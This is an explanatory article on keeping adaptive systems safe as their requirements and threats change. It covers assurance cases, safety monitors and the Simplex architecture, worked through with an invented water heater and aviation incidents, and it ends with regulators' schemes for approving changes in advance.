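# Change accommodation: assuring that an adaptive system will adapt safely to changing threats

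## Why a system that will change is hard to assure

Change accommodation means keeping a system fit for its purpose while its requirements, environment, objectives or threats change. The subject comes from dependable systems engineering, and it matters most where a failure can hurt people, as in vehicles, medical devices, industrial controllers and, more recently, software built on AI models. Before such a system goes into service, its developers usually have to persuade a regulator or customer that it is safe enough. If the system or its surroundings will be different in two years, the developers should also explain why it will stay safe over that time, but engineers disagree about what that explanation should contain.

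### The assurance case

To show that a system has a stated property in a stated setting, developers write an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Much of the difficulty with a changing system arises because this argument may no longer hold when the application or environment changes.

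*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the claims, evidence and arguments that make up an assurance case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result or a simulation. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

In *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Diemert and Weber (2022) illustrate their ideas with an invented water heater. Water flows in at a varying rate and temperature, a heating element warms it to a temperature that an operator has chosen (the setpoint), and it flows out as fast as it came in. They define a hazard as the outflowing water exceeding 90 °C for more than 2 seconds.

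Suppose for now that the heater's controller never changes. Its developers might first claim that the heater is safe, then replace that with a claim they can test, such as that the outflow will never exceed 90 °C for more than 2 seconds. As evidence they might offer simulations over a range of inflow rates and temperatures. They then have to show that the simulated conditions cover what the heater will meet in use, that the simulation behaves enough like a real tank, and that the controller in the simulation is the one in the product. If any of these is false, even flawless simulations may not support the claim. Each of these connecting statements is an assumption unless someone justifies it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) call them side claims in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*.

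### What a conventional case takes for granted

Conventional safety assurance depends on the installed controller being the same one that was tested. As Lee and colleagues describe the classical method in aerospace, rail and nuclear power, engineers build to a precise specification, look for hazards systematically and check the result against fixed requirements. The justification then changes little until the next design change or certification cycle. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes how engineers assemble the safety case by hand, often as a last step of development. According to Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, this approach assumes a fairly stable artefact, a fairly stable body of evidence, and people in charge of any changes.

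*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of one AI company's safety case, cites aviation, rail and nuclear energy as fields where operators maintain the case throughout a system's life. This is workable because changes come slowly enough for engineers to study each proposed modification and revise the case before the modified system goes back into service. The reviewers ask AI developers for something similar, including a list of events that should trigger a reassessment, such as a model update or new intelligence about threats. Without such a mechanism, they warn, even a well-built case "degrades silently".

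The environment needs the same attention. Engineers limit what they have to argue by defining an operational domain, the conditions in which a system is meant, and has been argued, to work safely. Diemert and Weber give the example of a parcel robot that drives on pavements. Its makers could restrict it to fair-weather days and a few downtown streets with similar-looking pavements. This reduces the uncertainty but makes the robot less useful, and the streets can still change. If the city painted some kerbs bright red to mark no-stopping zones, the robot might fail to find the pavement's edge. The permitted streets would be the same, but an assumption behind choosing them would no longer hold.

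Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three workshops, say that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes the assumed faults and threats as well as the physical surroundings. An argument can therefore expire even if nobody changes the system, or because someone other than its owner does. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications run on other companies' language models, which may be updated without notice, so the application's owner cannot freeze the configuration that the assurance case describes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that a case record how the system can change over the period its safety claim covers.

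### Systems that change themselves

A self-adaptive system changes its own behaviour during operation in response to changes in itself, its environment or its goals. It consists of a managed system, which does the primary job and acts on the world, and a managing system, which observes the managed system and its surroundings and decides how to change it. Self-adaptation is distinct from autonomy. A parcel robot with a fixed configuration may find its own way through a city without being self-adaptive, while an adaptive thermostat is self-adaptive but has very little autonomy.

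In Diemert and Weber's heater, the managed system includes a controller of a common type called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. In its standard form, such a controller computes the heating power *u* from the error *e*, the gap between the setpoint and the measured temperature:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The three constants, or gains, determine how strongly the controller responds to the present error, the accumulated error, and how fast the error is changing. Aggressive gains make the water heat quickly, but its temperature can overshoot the setpoint. The managing system uses both conventional analysis and learning methods to retune the gains so that the outflow reaches the new temperature in less than 60 seconds whenever the operator raises the setpoint. This goal only covers how quickly the water reaches the new temperature,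 so the managing system could meet it and still let the water get hot enough to scald someone.

Designers commonly build the managing system as a loop of four activities around a shared store of knowledge, abbreviated MAPE-K:

- Monitor: record observations of the heater and its water supply, and keep a model of the current state in the shared store.
- Analyse: compare that state with the goal. If the last rise in temperature took 80 seconds, say, generate candidate adaptation options. An adaptation option is one particular configuration that the managing system can put into effect, here a set of gains.
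- Plan: select the best option and work out how to move the heater from its present configuration to the new one.
- Execute: carry out the move.

After one turn of this loop, the controller is no longer the one the developers simulated. Simulating the new gains would only partly repair the argument, because the changeover can also cause harm. Diemert and Weber therefore call an adaptation safe only if neither the resulting configurations nor the steps for installing them can lead to a hazard. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, likewise require the specified properties to hold before, during and after an adaptation. They picture the managed system as a series of non-adaptive programs, each suited to particular conditions. A conventional assurance case then covers only one of these programs, and the developers still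 have to justify the others and the transitions between them.

*Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) lists fifteen sources of uncertainty that make an adaptive system hard to assure. Some, such as noisy sensors and simplified models, are common to engineering projects. Others come from adaptation itself. The system's structure changes as it adapts, so the managing system's model of it can become outdated, and a component that learns from limited data may behave in ways its designers did not foresee. Goals can also change, because customers want something new or a regulator changes the rules.

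### The people in the loop

Diagrams of the adaptation loop usually omit people, but Weyns and colleagues expect people to supply part of the assurance evidence throughout the system's life, since the system may be unable to assemble all of it automatically. They still describe self-adaptation as a shift of responsibility from engineers and administrators to the running system.

Security work shows why a system that will change is hard to assure. *Adaptive Security and Trust Management for Autonomous Messaging Systems* (Abie, Schulz and Savola, 2022) describes a system built to protect software that passes messages between other programs. The system learns patterns of activity and adjusts its defences while running. When it detects a new pattern, it alerts a security analyst, and someone must then judge whether the pattern is an attack and whether the existing defences are enough.

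The term "change-handling process" can therefore cover all the software and people that detect a need for change and then design, check, approve and install the change. For the heater, it covers the retuning loop and the manufacturer's engineers who read fault reports and send out new software. Dykstra describes a code change that a person requests, an AI model writes, a programming assistant edits, an automated pipeline tests, a reviewer approves and another pipeline installs. An assurance case that examined only the AI model would miss most of the places where such a change could go wrong. Weyns and colleagues also include people in their list of uncertainties, because systems commonly rely on correct actions by operators and administrators, who do not always act correctly.

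### Trust needed, trust now and trust later

Bloomfield and colleagues, who studied self-driving vehicles in the TIGARS project, say developers must answer three separate questions: how much trust the system needs, whether it deserves that trust when it enters service, and whether it will continue to deserve it.

How much trust a system needs depends on its use. A slow vehicle in a restricted area has different performance requirements from one that drives passengers along a motorway, and if a whole city relies on one fleet, everyone could also lose their transport at once. Conventional methods are best at assessing whether a system deserves that trust on its first day, using tests, proofs and simulations of the finished product. However, Bloomfield and colleagues found the available techniques for checking machine-learning components too immature to support claims about their behaviour.

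Acceptance tests provide much less evidence about an adaptive system's safety in later years than about its safety at delivery. A heater may keep its water below 90 °C throughout its acceptance trials and then retune itself unsafely in its second winter. Conversely, a product with a few known faults and a fast, careful repair process could be the safer choice over ten years. Assuring a system's future safety requires evidence about how it will change: whether anyone or anything will notice that a change is due, whether the change will be a good one, and whether it will reach the system intact.

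The term "change accommodation" comes from the Japanese DEOS Project (Dependable Engineering for Open Systems), which paired a "change accommodation cycle" with a "failure response cycle". The international standard IEC 62853, *Open systems dependability* (2018), uses the term to name one of the four perspectives from which an organisation should examine a system's life cycle.

### Changing environments and changing threats

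Environmental change may be sudden and expensive, but it is not intended to defeat the system. People who paint a kerb red, for example, are not trying to confuse a parcel robot. Engineers rely on this lack of intent more than they tend to mention. They use last year's water temperatures to estimate next year's, disregard some combinations of conditions because they almost never occur, and expect a fix to keep working until the environment changes again for unrelated reasons.

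An attacker undermines each of these habits. The attacker chooses the change, and will choose the rare combination because the defenders set it aside. Dykstra points out that defenders have to deal with uncertainty across the whole system, while an attacker needs only one gap they missed. When defenders block one route, they give the attacker a reason to look for another, so a successful adaptation can bring on the next change in the threat. Past frequencies are a poor guide because an attack that has never occurred may become common within a week of its discovery.

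Attackers can also target the mechanism that lets a system change, which a fixed system does not have. An attacker who can falsify the temperature readings that reach the heater's managing system does not need to break into the controller, because the managing system, working as designed, may respond by installing dangerous gains. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask developers to consider hostile events as well as benign ones, and attacks on the mechanism of change itself. The fifteen sources of uncertainty in the catalogue by Weyns and colleagues do not include an adversary. Methods designed around that catalogue may cope well with drifting sensors and shifting demand, but showing that they cope with an adversary who studies and exploits the adaptation would require a separate argument.

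### Where engineers disagree

Researchers have proposed many ways to extend or replace the conventional assurance case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) lists dynamic assurance cases, runtime certification, evolving safety cases and through-life assurance, among other names. The proposals differ in technique, and three disputed questions underlie them.

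Developers may need to assure the process that handles change as well as the system it changes. Diemert and Weber judge whether a self-adaptive system is safety-critical by the managed system alone, since only that part acts on the world, but they still expect an assurance case to cover how the managing system carries out a change. Weyns and colleagues also want evidence for the tools, human activities and processes that produce the assurance.

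Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the process for handling change must itself change, because threats will develop beyond what any fixed version can handle. But each revision means re-examining the part of the assurance case that relied on the old process.

Developers may not be able to measure, before deployment, how ready a system is for threats that nobody has seen yet. They can test only against attacks that someone has thought of, but a claim about the system's future safety has to cover the others too.

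## The view that safety should be kept out of reach of adaptation

Developers who cannot predict how an adaptive controller will behave next year can still limit the harm it does by putting a safety monitor between it and the hazard. A safety monitor is a simple, separate component that detects approaching danger and then takes over or shuts the system down. On this view, the controller is free to adapt, but the monitor should stay fixed. If the monitor on a water heater works, the outflow stays within the scalding limit whatever gains the managing system has chosen, even if an attacker influenced the choice.

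Conventional assurance suits such a monitor because the monitor is small enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly and does not change after they test it. They can put most of their effort into it and make only modest claims about everything else. They also have less need to forecast threats, provided that every threat has to push the system through the same few dangerous states before it harms anyone.

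### A monitor on the water heater

Diemert and Weber sort adaptations into four types according to how they affect the system's safety and its safety case. Type 0 adaptations do not affect any safety-critical function. For example, a parcel robot could learn a local accent without affecting its steering, and its makers could support that claim by running the voice interface on a separate computer and network.

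Retuning a heater's gains badly can overheat the water, but adding a monitor can make retuning a Type 0 adaptation too. In Diemert and Weber's design, if the outflowing water exceeds 90 °C, the monitor closes a valve and cuts the heater's power within 2 seconds. This prevents the hazard, which is an outflow above 90 °C for more than 2 seconds. Cutting the power alone might not be enough, because the water already in the tank would stay hot.

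The developers must then argue that the adaptation does not interfere with the safety-critical functions, and they must complete that part of the safety case at design time, so that it does not change while the heater runs. They must show that retuning cannot impair the monitor's response, and that the monitor reliably measures and responds to dangerous temperatures. Their evidence might include a thermometer that the managing system does not share, a design in which no software can alter the 90 °C limit, and timed trials of the valve at full flow. None of this evidence depends on the gains, so the managing system could retune the heater every day without invalidating the case.

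Diemert and Weber add that designers can use a monitor only if the main function can be separated from detecting and responding to hazardous conditions. A heater easily meets this requirement because one thermometer is enough to detect the danger.

### Switching to a simpler controller

A heater can shut down, but many systems have to keep working. Their designers can add a backup controller, in an arrangement that engineers call the Simplex architecture. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented it in 1998 as a way to upgrade control systems safely while they run, so accommodating change was part of its purpose early on. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for mission-critical engineering, summarises the idea: a powerful component that nobody has verified may do the work, but only while a simpler component that engineers have verified supervises it. The arrangement works in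 four steps:

1. The complex controller runs the equipment. It may learn, retune itself or contain a neural network, and nobody has proved it safe.
2. A monitor compares the state of the equipment with a safe envelope, a range of states that the developers worked out in advance.
3. If the state approaches the edge of the envelope, a switch disconnects the complex controller and connects the backup.
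4. The backup, which the developers have verified, keeps the equipment inside the envelope, usually with poorer performance.

The switch has to happen early enough for the backup to work. Suppose a heater's backup is a fixed, low-power thermostat, and the water can warm by another 4 °C after the switch because the heating element is still hot. The switch then has to happen at 86 °C or below to keep the water under 90 °C. An inaccurate thermometer would require a lower threshold. Each allowance makes the heater safer but removes some of the range in which the adaptive controller was useful.

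Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets out a framework for aircraft functions that are complex or that developers have not assured by other means. A monitor checks the function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the function is misbehaving or driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function. ASTM International offers this as an alternative or an addition to design-time assurance. One of the standard's worked examples is an adaptive flight controller, based on a neural network, for an unmanned aircraft.

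A monitor can save developers much work on the complex part of a system. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe aircraft guidelines that allow a system needing Level A assurance, the highest level, to combine a main channel built to Level C with a monitor built to Level A.

Recent work applies the same pattern to machine learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that tests and proofs before deployment leave a gap because the environment can shift, sensors can give misleading readings, and learned and physical components can interact in unanticipated ways. It recommends a Simplex-style loop to cover that gap. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) concerns autonomous systems that rely on deep learning, and *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework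 for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends run-time assurance to a vehicle's whole mission. In *GURU*, learned agents replace the complex controller, and a rules engine decides when to rely on a verified tool instead, such as an algorithm for detecting and avoiding other aircraft.

### Complex and simple channels in service

The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK has a complex primary system and a simple secondary one, either of which can shut down the reactor. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it tests its own hardware and manages its own redundancy. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system does much less, and it is hard-wired and does not depend on software.

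The two systems differ so much because identical copies tend to have the same faults. *GURU* reports that operating experience with digital nuclear controls suggests that software faults common to every copy are the main cause of simultaneous failures, and that using different designs is the established defence.

Airbus's flight control systems have long used channels of different designs. Littlewood and Rushby wrote in 2012 that these systems had accumulated "massive operational exposure" with apparently no critical failure where the designers had used such diversity. This is good evidence for pairing unlike channels. It is weaker evidence for keeping safety out of reach of adaptation, because the channels at Sizewell and in the Airbus fleets do not learn new behaviour in service, so no monitor there has had to contain the faults of a program that keeps changing.

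### What a monitor can guarantee

A monitor can enforce safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, but not liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, because it can respond only to what has happened so far. If the outflow has been above 90 °C for 3 seconds, the temperature record already proves a safety violation. But if the requirement is that the water eventually reaches the setpoint, an hour of lukewarm water doesn't prove a violation, because the water might still reach the setpoint later. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification?*, cites several analyses showing that monitoring can ensure only safety properties.

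Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. Measuring the temperature at the sixtieth second shows whether the heater's managing system has met its goal of reaching a raised setpoint in less than 60 seconds.

Rushby illustrates the point with an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its four engines lost power over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers control fuel transfer, and the one with the better health rating sends the commands. Both had known faults that day. The one with the better rating computed correct commands, but they never reached the pumps because it could not send anything over the data bus that linked it to other equipment.

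The crew received no timely warning. A separate component measured the fuel levels and could raise its own low-fuel alarm. According to the UK air accident investigators' report, *AAR 4/2007* (AAIB, 2007), the flight warning computer ignored this alarm because at least one of the two control computers still appeared to be working. The crew found the problem themselves and landed safely at Amsterdam on three engines.

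The fuel system had failed to do something it should eventually have done, and no monitor could have detected that as a violation without a time limit. Rushby suggests requiring the pumps to activate at least once per hour. Engineers would still have to choose the limit carefully. If it is too long, a tank may empty before the alarm sounds, and if it is too short, the alarm will sound on flights where no fuel needs to move.

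Littlewood and Rushby prefer to monitor the distribution of fuel among the tanks. An uneven distribution would have shown up early in the flight, and they expect monitoring for it to produce few false alarms. Checking each computer against its own requirements would have done little good, because the requirements wrongly counted a computer as healthy when it could not send commands. They recommend taking the properties to monitor from the safety case for the whole system, and others have extended this idea to monitoring the case's assumptions.

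### The cost of needless intervention

Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the A340's designers had the aircraft disregard the low-fuel alarm to avoid false warnings. False warnings matter more than they may seem, because a monitor spends nearly all its time in situations where it should do nothing.

*A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) considers an aircraft that normally flies on conventional controls. A monitor switches it to an adaptive controller only when the conventional controls cannot cope, for instance after damage. This is the reverse of a Simplex design, where the monitor switches away from the adaptive controller, but both rely on a monitor that intervenes when it should and only then. A certifier might tolerate some doubt about a controller that takes over an otherwise doomed aircraft, but would worry a great deal about the mechanism that activates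 it.

Littlewood and Rushby describe the quality of the monitor, the simple channel, by the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail critically. They use this unusual measure because failures of two channels are rarely independent. Two conventionally built channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands will usually fail together more often than once in a million, since some demands are harder than others and a demand that defeats one channel is more likely to defeat the other. In Rushby's example, a system that is 0.999 reliable should fail about once in 1,000 demands. If it has a 0.999 probability of perfection, then out of 1,000 systems built in a similar way, only one should ever fail.

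This makes the two channels easier to combine. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B, and suppose that either can make the system safe. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B$$

where *p*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that A fails on a demand and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that B is imperfect. The multiplication is legitimate because, once *p*<sub>A</sub> is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere reveals nothing more about whether A will fail on this particular demand.

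Assessors do not know the two probabilities exactly, and a reason to doubt one may also be a reason to doubt the other. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for faults common to both channels, such as a shared misunderstanding of the requirements. With *C* at 10⁻⁵, *p*<sub>A</sub> at 10⁻³ and *p*<sub>B</sub> at 10⁻², the probability of failure is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. Half of that comes from *C*, so making the simple channel perfect would only halve the figure.

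Rushby's formula for the monitored aircraft adds the risk of switching when there is no need:

$$\text{risk} \le f\,c_1\,(C + P_{A1}P_{B1}) + (1-f)\,c_2\,P_{B2}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *f* | Proportion of flights on which adaptive mode is needed |
| *c*<sub>1</sub> | Cost of failing to switch when the aircraft should |
| *c*<sub>2</sub> | Cost of switching when it should not |
| *C* | Probability of a failure from faults common to both channels |
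| *P*<sub>A1</sub> | Probability that the complex channel, A, fails to act when action is needed |
| *P*<sub>B1</sub> | Probability that the monitor, B, is imperfect in a way that could make it miss a real need |
| *P*<sub>B2</sub> | Probability that the monitor is imperfect in a way that could make it trigger needlessly |

The first term is the risk from missed emergencies and the second is the risk from needless switching. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one flight in 100,000 needs adaptive mode, so *f* is 10⁻⁵. Let both costs be 1, the bracket 0.01 and *P*<sub>B2</sub> 10⁻⁴. Then

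$$\text{missed emergencies: } 10^{-5} \times 1 \times 0.01 = 10^{-7}$$

$$\text{needless switching: } (1 - 10^{-5}) \times 1 \times 10^{-4} \approx 10^{-4}$$

Needless switching contributes about 1,000 times as much to the bound as missed emergencies do, so eliminating missed emergencies would reduce the total by only about 0.1 per cent. The two terms would be equal only if *P*<sub>B2</sub> fell to about 10⁻⁷ or a missed emergency did about 1,000 times as much harm as a needless switch. The second condition may well hold for a water heater, where a missed emergency scalds someone and a needless switch only makes the shower cold.

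The factor of 1,000 is also pessimistic, because the formula treats an imperfect monitor as though it triggered needlessly on every flight. In their 2012 paper, Littlewood and Rushby multiply *P*<sub>B2</sub> by the rate at which an imperfect monitor would trigger needlessly. If that happened on one flight in 1,000, the second term in the example would fall to about 10⁻⁷, the same as the first. They think testing could support a rate of around 10⁻³, in which case a *P*<sub>B2</sub> of about 10⁻³ might be enough where they would otherwise want 10⁻⁶. They also add terms for failures in equipment that the monitor shares with the main channel, such as sensors.

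### A monitor that worked as designed

A needless intervention endangered American Airlines flight 903 on 12 May 1997. The Airbus A300 stalled and banked to 56 degrees, then pitched, yawed and rolled for about 34 seconds before the crew regained control at around 13,000 feet. One passenger suffered serious injuries and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, according to the Aviation Safety Network.

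During the upset, the cockpit displays went blank. The designers of the monitoring software had assumed that a roll rate above 40 degrees per second must be a false reading from a faulty data bus, and had programmed it to reset the bus when it received one. The roll rate was real, and the reset took away the pilots' main instruments when they most needed them. In 1998 the US accident investigator, the NTSB, asked for a software change to prevent this reset during an upset.

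A mathematical proof that the monitor met its specification would not have helped, because the monitor did what its designers had specified. Littlewood and Rushby therefore distinguish the perfection of a monitor from the fidelity of the property it checks, meaning how well that property indicates the event of interest. A high roll rate was a poor indicator of a faulty bus. Rushby wrote in 2009 that the most likely flaw in a monitor was a flawed safety case, which would lead it to check the wrong properties correctly.

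Extreme readings are most likely to be real when an aircraft is out of control, so the timing was not simply bad luck. This monitor was most prone to false alarms when they would do the most damage. Multiplying the average chance of a false alarm by the average damage it would do would have understated the risk. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution for this bus and suggest alternatives, including a fault-tolerant bus. They are more optimistic about the A340, where a false alarm would probably only have sent the pilots to their troubleshooting procedures.

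Even a simple checker may rest on assumptions that its designers have overlooked. Rushby modelled a pair of identical controllers with a checker that raised a fault flag whenever their outputs differed, then used an automated tool to search for cases where the flag failed. The tool found that both controllers could go wrong in the same way, that they could receive different inputs and still produce matching outputs, and that both could receive the same wrong input. Once Rushby added assumptions to rule out these cases, the tool could prove that the pair either gave the correct output or raised the flag. The developers of a real system would have to justify all three assumptions.

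### Functions that have no safe place to stop

A monitor's designers must give it a safe action to take when it detects danger. A reactor can shut down and a heater can close its valve, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. As Littlewood and Rushby put it, a monitor turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which may itself be dangerous. Some larger system then has to compensate for the lost function.

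Other functions have safe states but are useless in them. Diemert and Weber joke that the safest parcel robot is one that never leaves the garage. On the street, the robot has to find the edge of the pavement, and so would a monitor that kept it off the road. A monitor that used the same kind of learned vision as the robot would no longer be simple. If it used a crude rule instead, such as stopping the robot whenever the edge was unclear, the robot might stand still for most of the day, and it might stop halfway across a road.

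Defenders of the approach have a good reply for systems with redundant equipment, because these can switch to another working component. In 2005, a unit that supplied flight data to the autopilot of a Boeing 777 near Perth restarted with two faulty accelerometers. Its restart procedure assumed at most one would be faulty, and the autopilot ended up responding to essentially random data. Rushby points out that the autopilot could have switched to a different source of air data. A second unit may work even if it runs the same software, because its sensors are unlikely to have failed in the same way.

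This reply does little for the parcel robot, whose difficulty is seeing the pavement. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend safety monitors for self-driving vehicles "where feasible", to reduce the trust that developers must place in machine-learning components. This aim is more modest than letting the learned part go without strong assurance. For an adaptive controller that has to run all the time, Rushby suggests proving that it is safe for any values it might learn, so that learning affects only its performance.

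### When the threats move on

A fixed monitor can also go out of date. Rushby expects violated assumptions to be the main source of software failure, and one cause of such violations is "software aging", where the software stays the same while its environment changes. A heater built for a factory might end up in a nursery, where its monitor would still correctly enforce the 90 °C limit even though water well below that temperature can scald a child.

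The best defence against this is to monitor the harm rather than its causes. Water at 95 °C is dangerous whether a worn sensor, a bad set of gains or a new kind of cyberattack made it that hot, so a temperature limit can remain useful even when new threats replace the ones its designers knew about. This approach works well for physical hazards with a stable, measurable limit, but less well where the harm is hard to measure and the monitor has to recognise the attack instead. In the messaging system that Abie and colleagues describe, for example, operators must decide whether a new pattern of activity is hostile.

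Even a well-chosen limit leaves the monitor open to attack. An attacker could keep it from triggering by making its thermometer read low, or shut the heater down by making the thermometer read high. The probabilities in Rushby's formula cover such attacks only if they allow for deliberate interference, because an attacker can trigger an otherwise rare fault on every flight. Attackers also have years to study a monitor that never changes.

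Changes elsewhere can undermine a monitor too. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, review telecommunications networks in which several AI controllers share infrastructure. One controller may use more resources to speed up traffic while another cuts resources to save energy. Each decision may be acceptable on its own, yet together they can degrade the service. A change in the state of the network can also invalidate the assumptions behind a decision that was acceptable an hour earlier. A separate monitor on each controller could miss the problem, because the service can degrade without any controller breaking its own limits.

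The manufacturer can replace an outdated monitor, but the safety case then has to cover how the manufacturer designs, checks and installs the new one.

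## The view that changes should be approved in advance

A manufacturer could be required to get approval before replacing an outdated monitor or anything else that safety depends on. In the strict form of this view, the manufacturer freezes the system at approval and assesses every later change afresh. In a looser form, the approver accepts a range of changes at the outset, and the manufacturer can then make any change within that range without asking again.

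### Freezing the system

In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid divide a fresh assessment into a damage phase, in which engineers find the parts of the safety argument that a change undermines, and a recovery phase, in which they repair those parts. Their account draws partly on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce.

Suppose the makers of a water heater with a fixed controller can no longer buy its 4 kW heating element and want to fit a 6 kW one. Their simulations assumed the old element, so the results no longer support the claim that the water stays within the scalding limit. The engineers trace every other claim that relied on those simulations. They then rerun the simulations with the new element, find that the water temperature now overshoots, and reduce the controller's gains. This change may in turn undermine the evidence that the heater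 warms up quickly enough. Kelly and McDermid expect engineers to repeat this process several times before the argument is consistent again.

They found that engineers have the most trouble seeing these indirect effects, often because nobody wrote down the assumptions behind a claim. Some changes never reach the assessors. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in a train cab. If it sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, and a safety case that relies on their response is then wrong even though the train hasn't changed since it was approved.

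Civil aviation applies the strict form of this view to software. Under DO-178C, the guidelines that US and European regulators accept for airborne software, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. This evidence applies to only one version, so when developers change the code, they have to work out what the change affects and produce new evidence for those parts. A controller that retuned itself in flight would be operating without that new evidence.

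Both regulators applied the same reasoning to machine learning in 2024. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance that year covered models that finish learning before approval, but not those that keep learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap for AI safety assurance also treated "learned" and "learning" systems as separate assurance problems.

Freezing a system keeps the evidence about it valid for longer, but also prevents the system from improving. Healthcare Dive reported in late 2024 that medical devices using AI were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time. A locked diagnostic model may become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and see different patients, and each correction could require another application to the regulator.

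### Ten settings that are safe everywhere

Under the looser form, the developers of a self-adaptive heater could get its settings approved before it leaves the factory. In one version of Diemert and Weber's heater, the managing system chooses among ten sets of controller gains, and the developers have shown by analysis and simulation that each set keeps the water within the scalding limit anywhere in the operational domain. Diemert and Weber call this a Type I adaptation. Unlike the Type 0 adaptations of a heater with an independent monitor, a Type I adaptation can cause a hazard if something goes wrong, because the gains affect safety.

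The managing system could use machine learning to choose among the ten without weakening the argument. A poor choice might make the water heat slowly, but every available choice is safe. The developers could approve infinitely many settings, such as every combination of gains within certain limits. They could not simulate each one, so they would need an argument that covers the whole range, like the proof that Rushby suggests for adaptive controllers.

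Ten safe settings do not guarantee ten safe heaters, because the heater also has to move between them. There are 90 possible moves from one setting to another. Part of the heating power comes from the accumulated error multiplied by the gain *K*<sub>i</sub>. Suppose the accumulated error is 50 degree-seconds and the managing system raises *K*<sub>i</sub> from 0.02 to 0.08 kW per degree-second:

$$0.02 \times 50 = 1\ \text{kW} \quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.08 \times 50 = 4\ \text{kW}$$

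This part of the heating power quadruples instantly, although the water is no colder than before. The developers could prevent the jump by resetting the accumulated error at each changeover, but they would have to include that step in the design and show that it works.

### Settings that are safe only under stated conditions

Requiring every setting to be safe everywhere rules out settings that would work well in particular places. In a Type II adaptation, each setting is safe only under stated conditions, and the managing system must establish that those conditions hold before using the setting.

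Diemert and Weber again give the heater ten settings. It leaves the factory on option 1, a cautious setting that is safe for a wide range of inflow rates and temperatures. Someone then installs it in a northern community where the water arrives fast and very cold. Option 9 has large gains that suit fast inflow below 2 °C. The managing system records the inflow for an extended period, and a statistical analysis shows with high confidence that it is consistently fast and below 2 °C. The managing system then installs option 9 and updates its own copy of the safety case with the new conditions and the evidence for them.

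Each adaptation narrows the operational domain. If *D*<sub>0</sub> is the original domain and *C*<sub>n</sub> is the set of conditions that the *n*th adaptation requires, then the domain that remains is

$$D_n = D_{n-1} \cap C_n$$

so it can shrink or stay the same, but never grow. This is awkward for a heater in a place with seasons. A winter's readings may give high confidence about the inflow in winter, but in June the water could reach 8 °C. Returning to option 1 would widen the domain again, so on a strict reading it is not a Type II adaptation. The developers would have to justify that return separately, as a safe way of handling conditions that no longer hold.

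The two types place these obligations on the safety case:

| Subject of the argument | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|
| Available settings | The managing system uses only settings defined at design time | The same |
| Safety of each setting | Safe throughout the operational domain | Safe where its stated conditions hold |
| Changeover | The managing system carries it out safely | The same |
| Present conditions | No further argument | Evidence gathered in use shows that the current setting's conditions hold |
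| Conditions that stop holding | No further argument | The system handles this safely, or it is acceptably unlikely |
| Safety case in use | Stays the same | The managing system updates part of it |

Diemert and Weber have tried their scheme only on the invented heater. They admit that in practice they would probably just fit the heater with an independent monitor, but they use it to represent systems where such a monitor is not feasible. Their remaining category, Type III, covers adaptation options that developers cannot define in advance, so the system has to assess them as it runs.

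### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to medical devices in advance. It first proposed this for AI devices in 2019, and a law passed in December 2022 allows manufacturers to make significant changes without a new application if the changes follow a plan that FDA has already authorised. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the new final version that FDA issued in August 2025.

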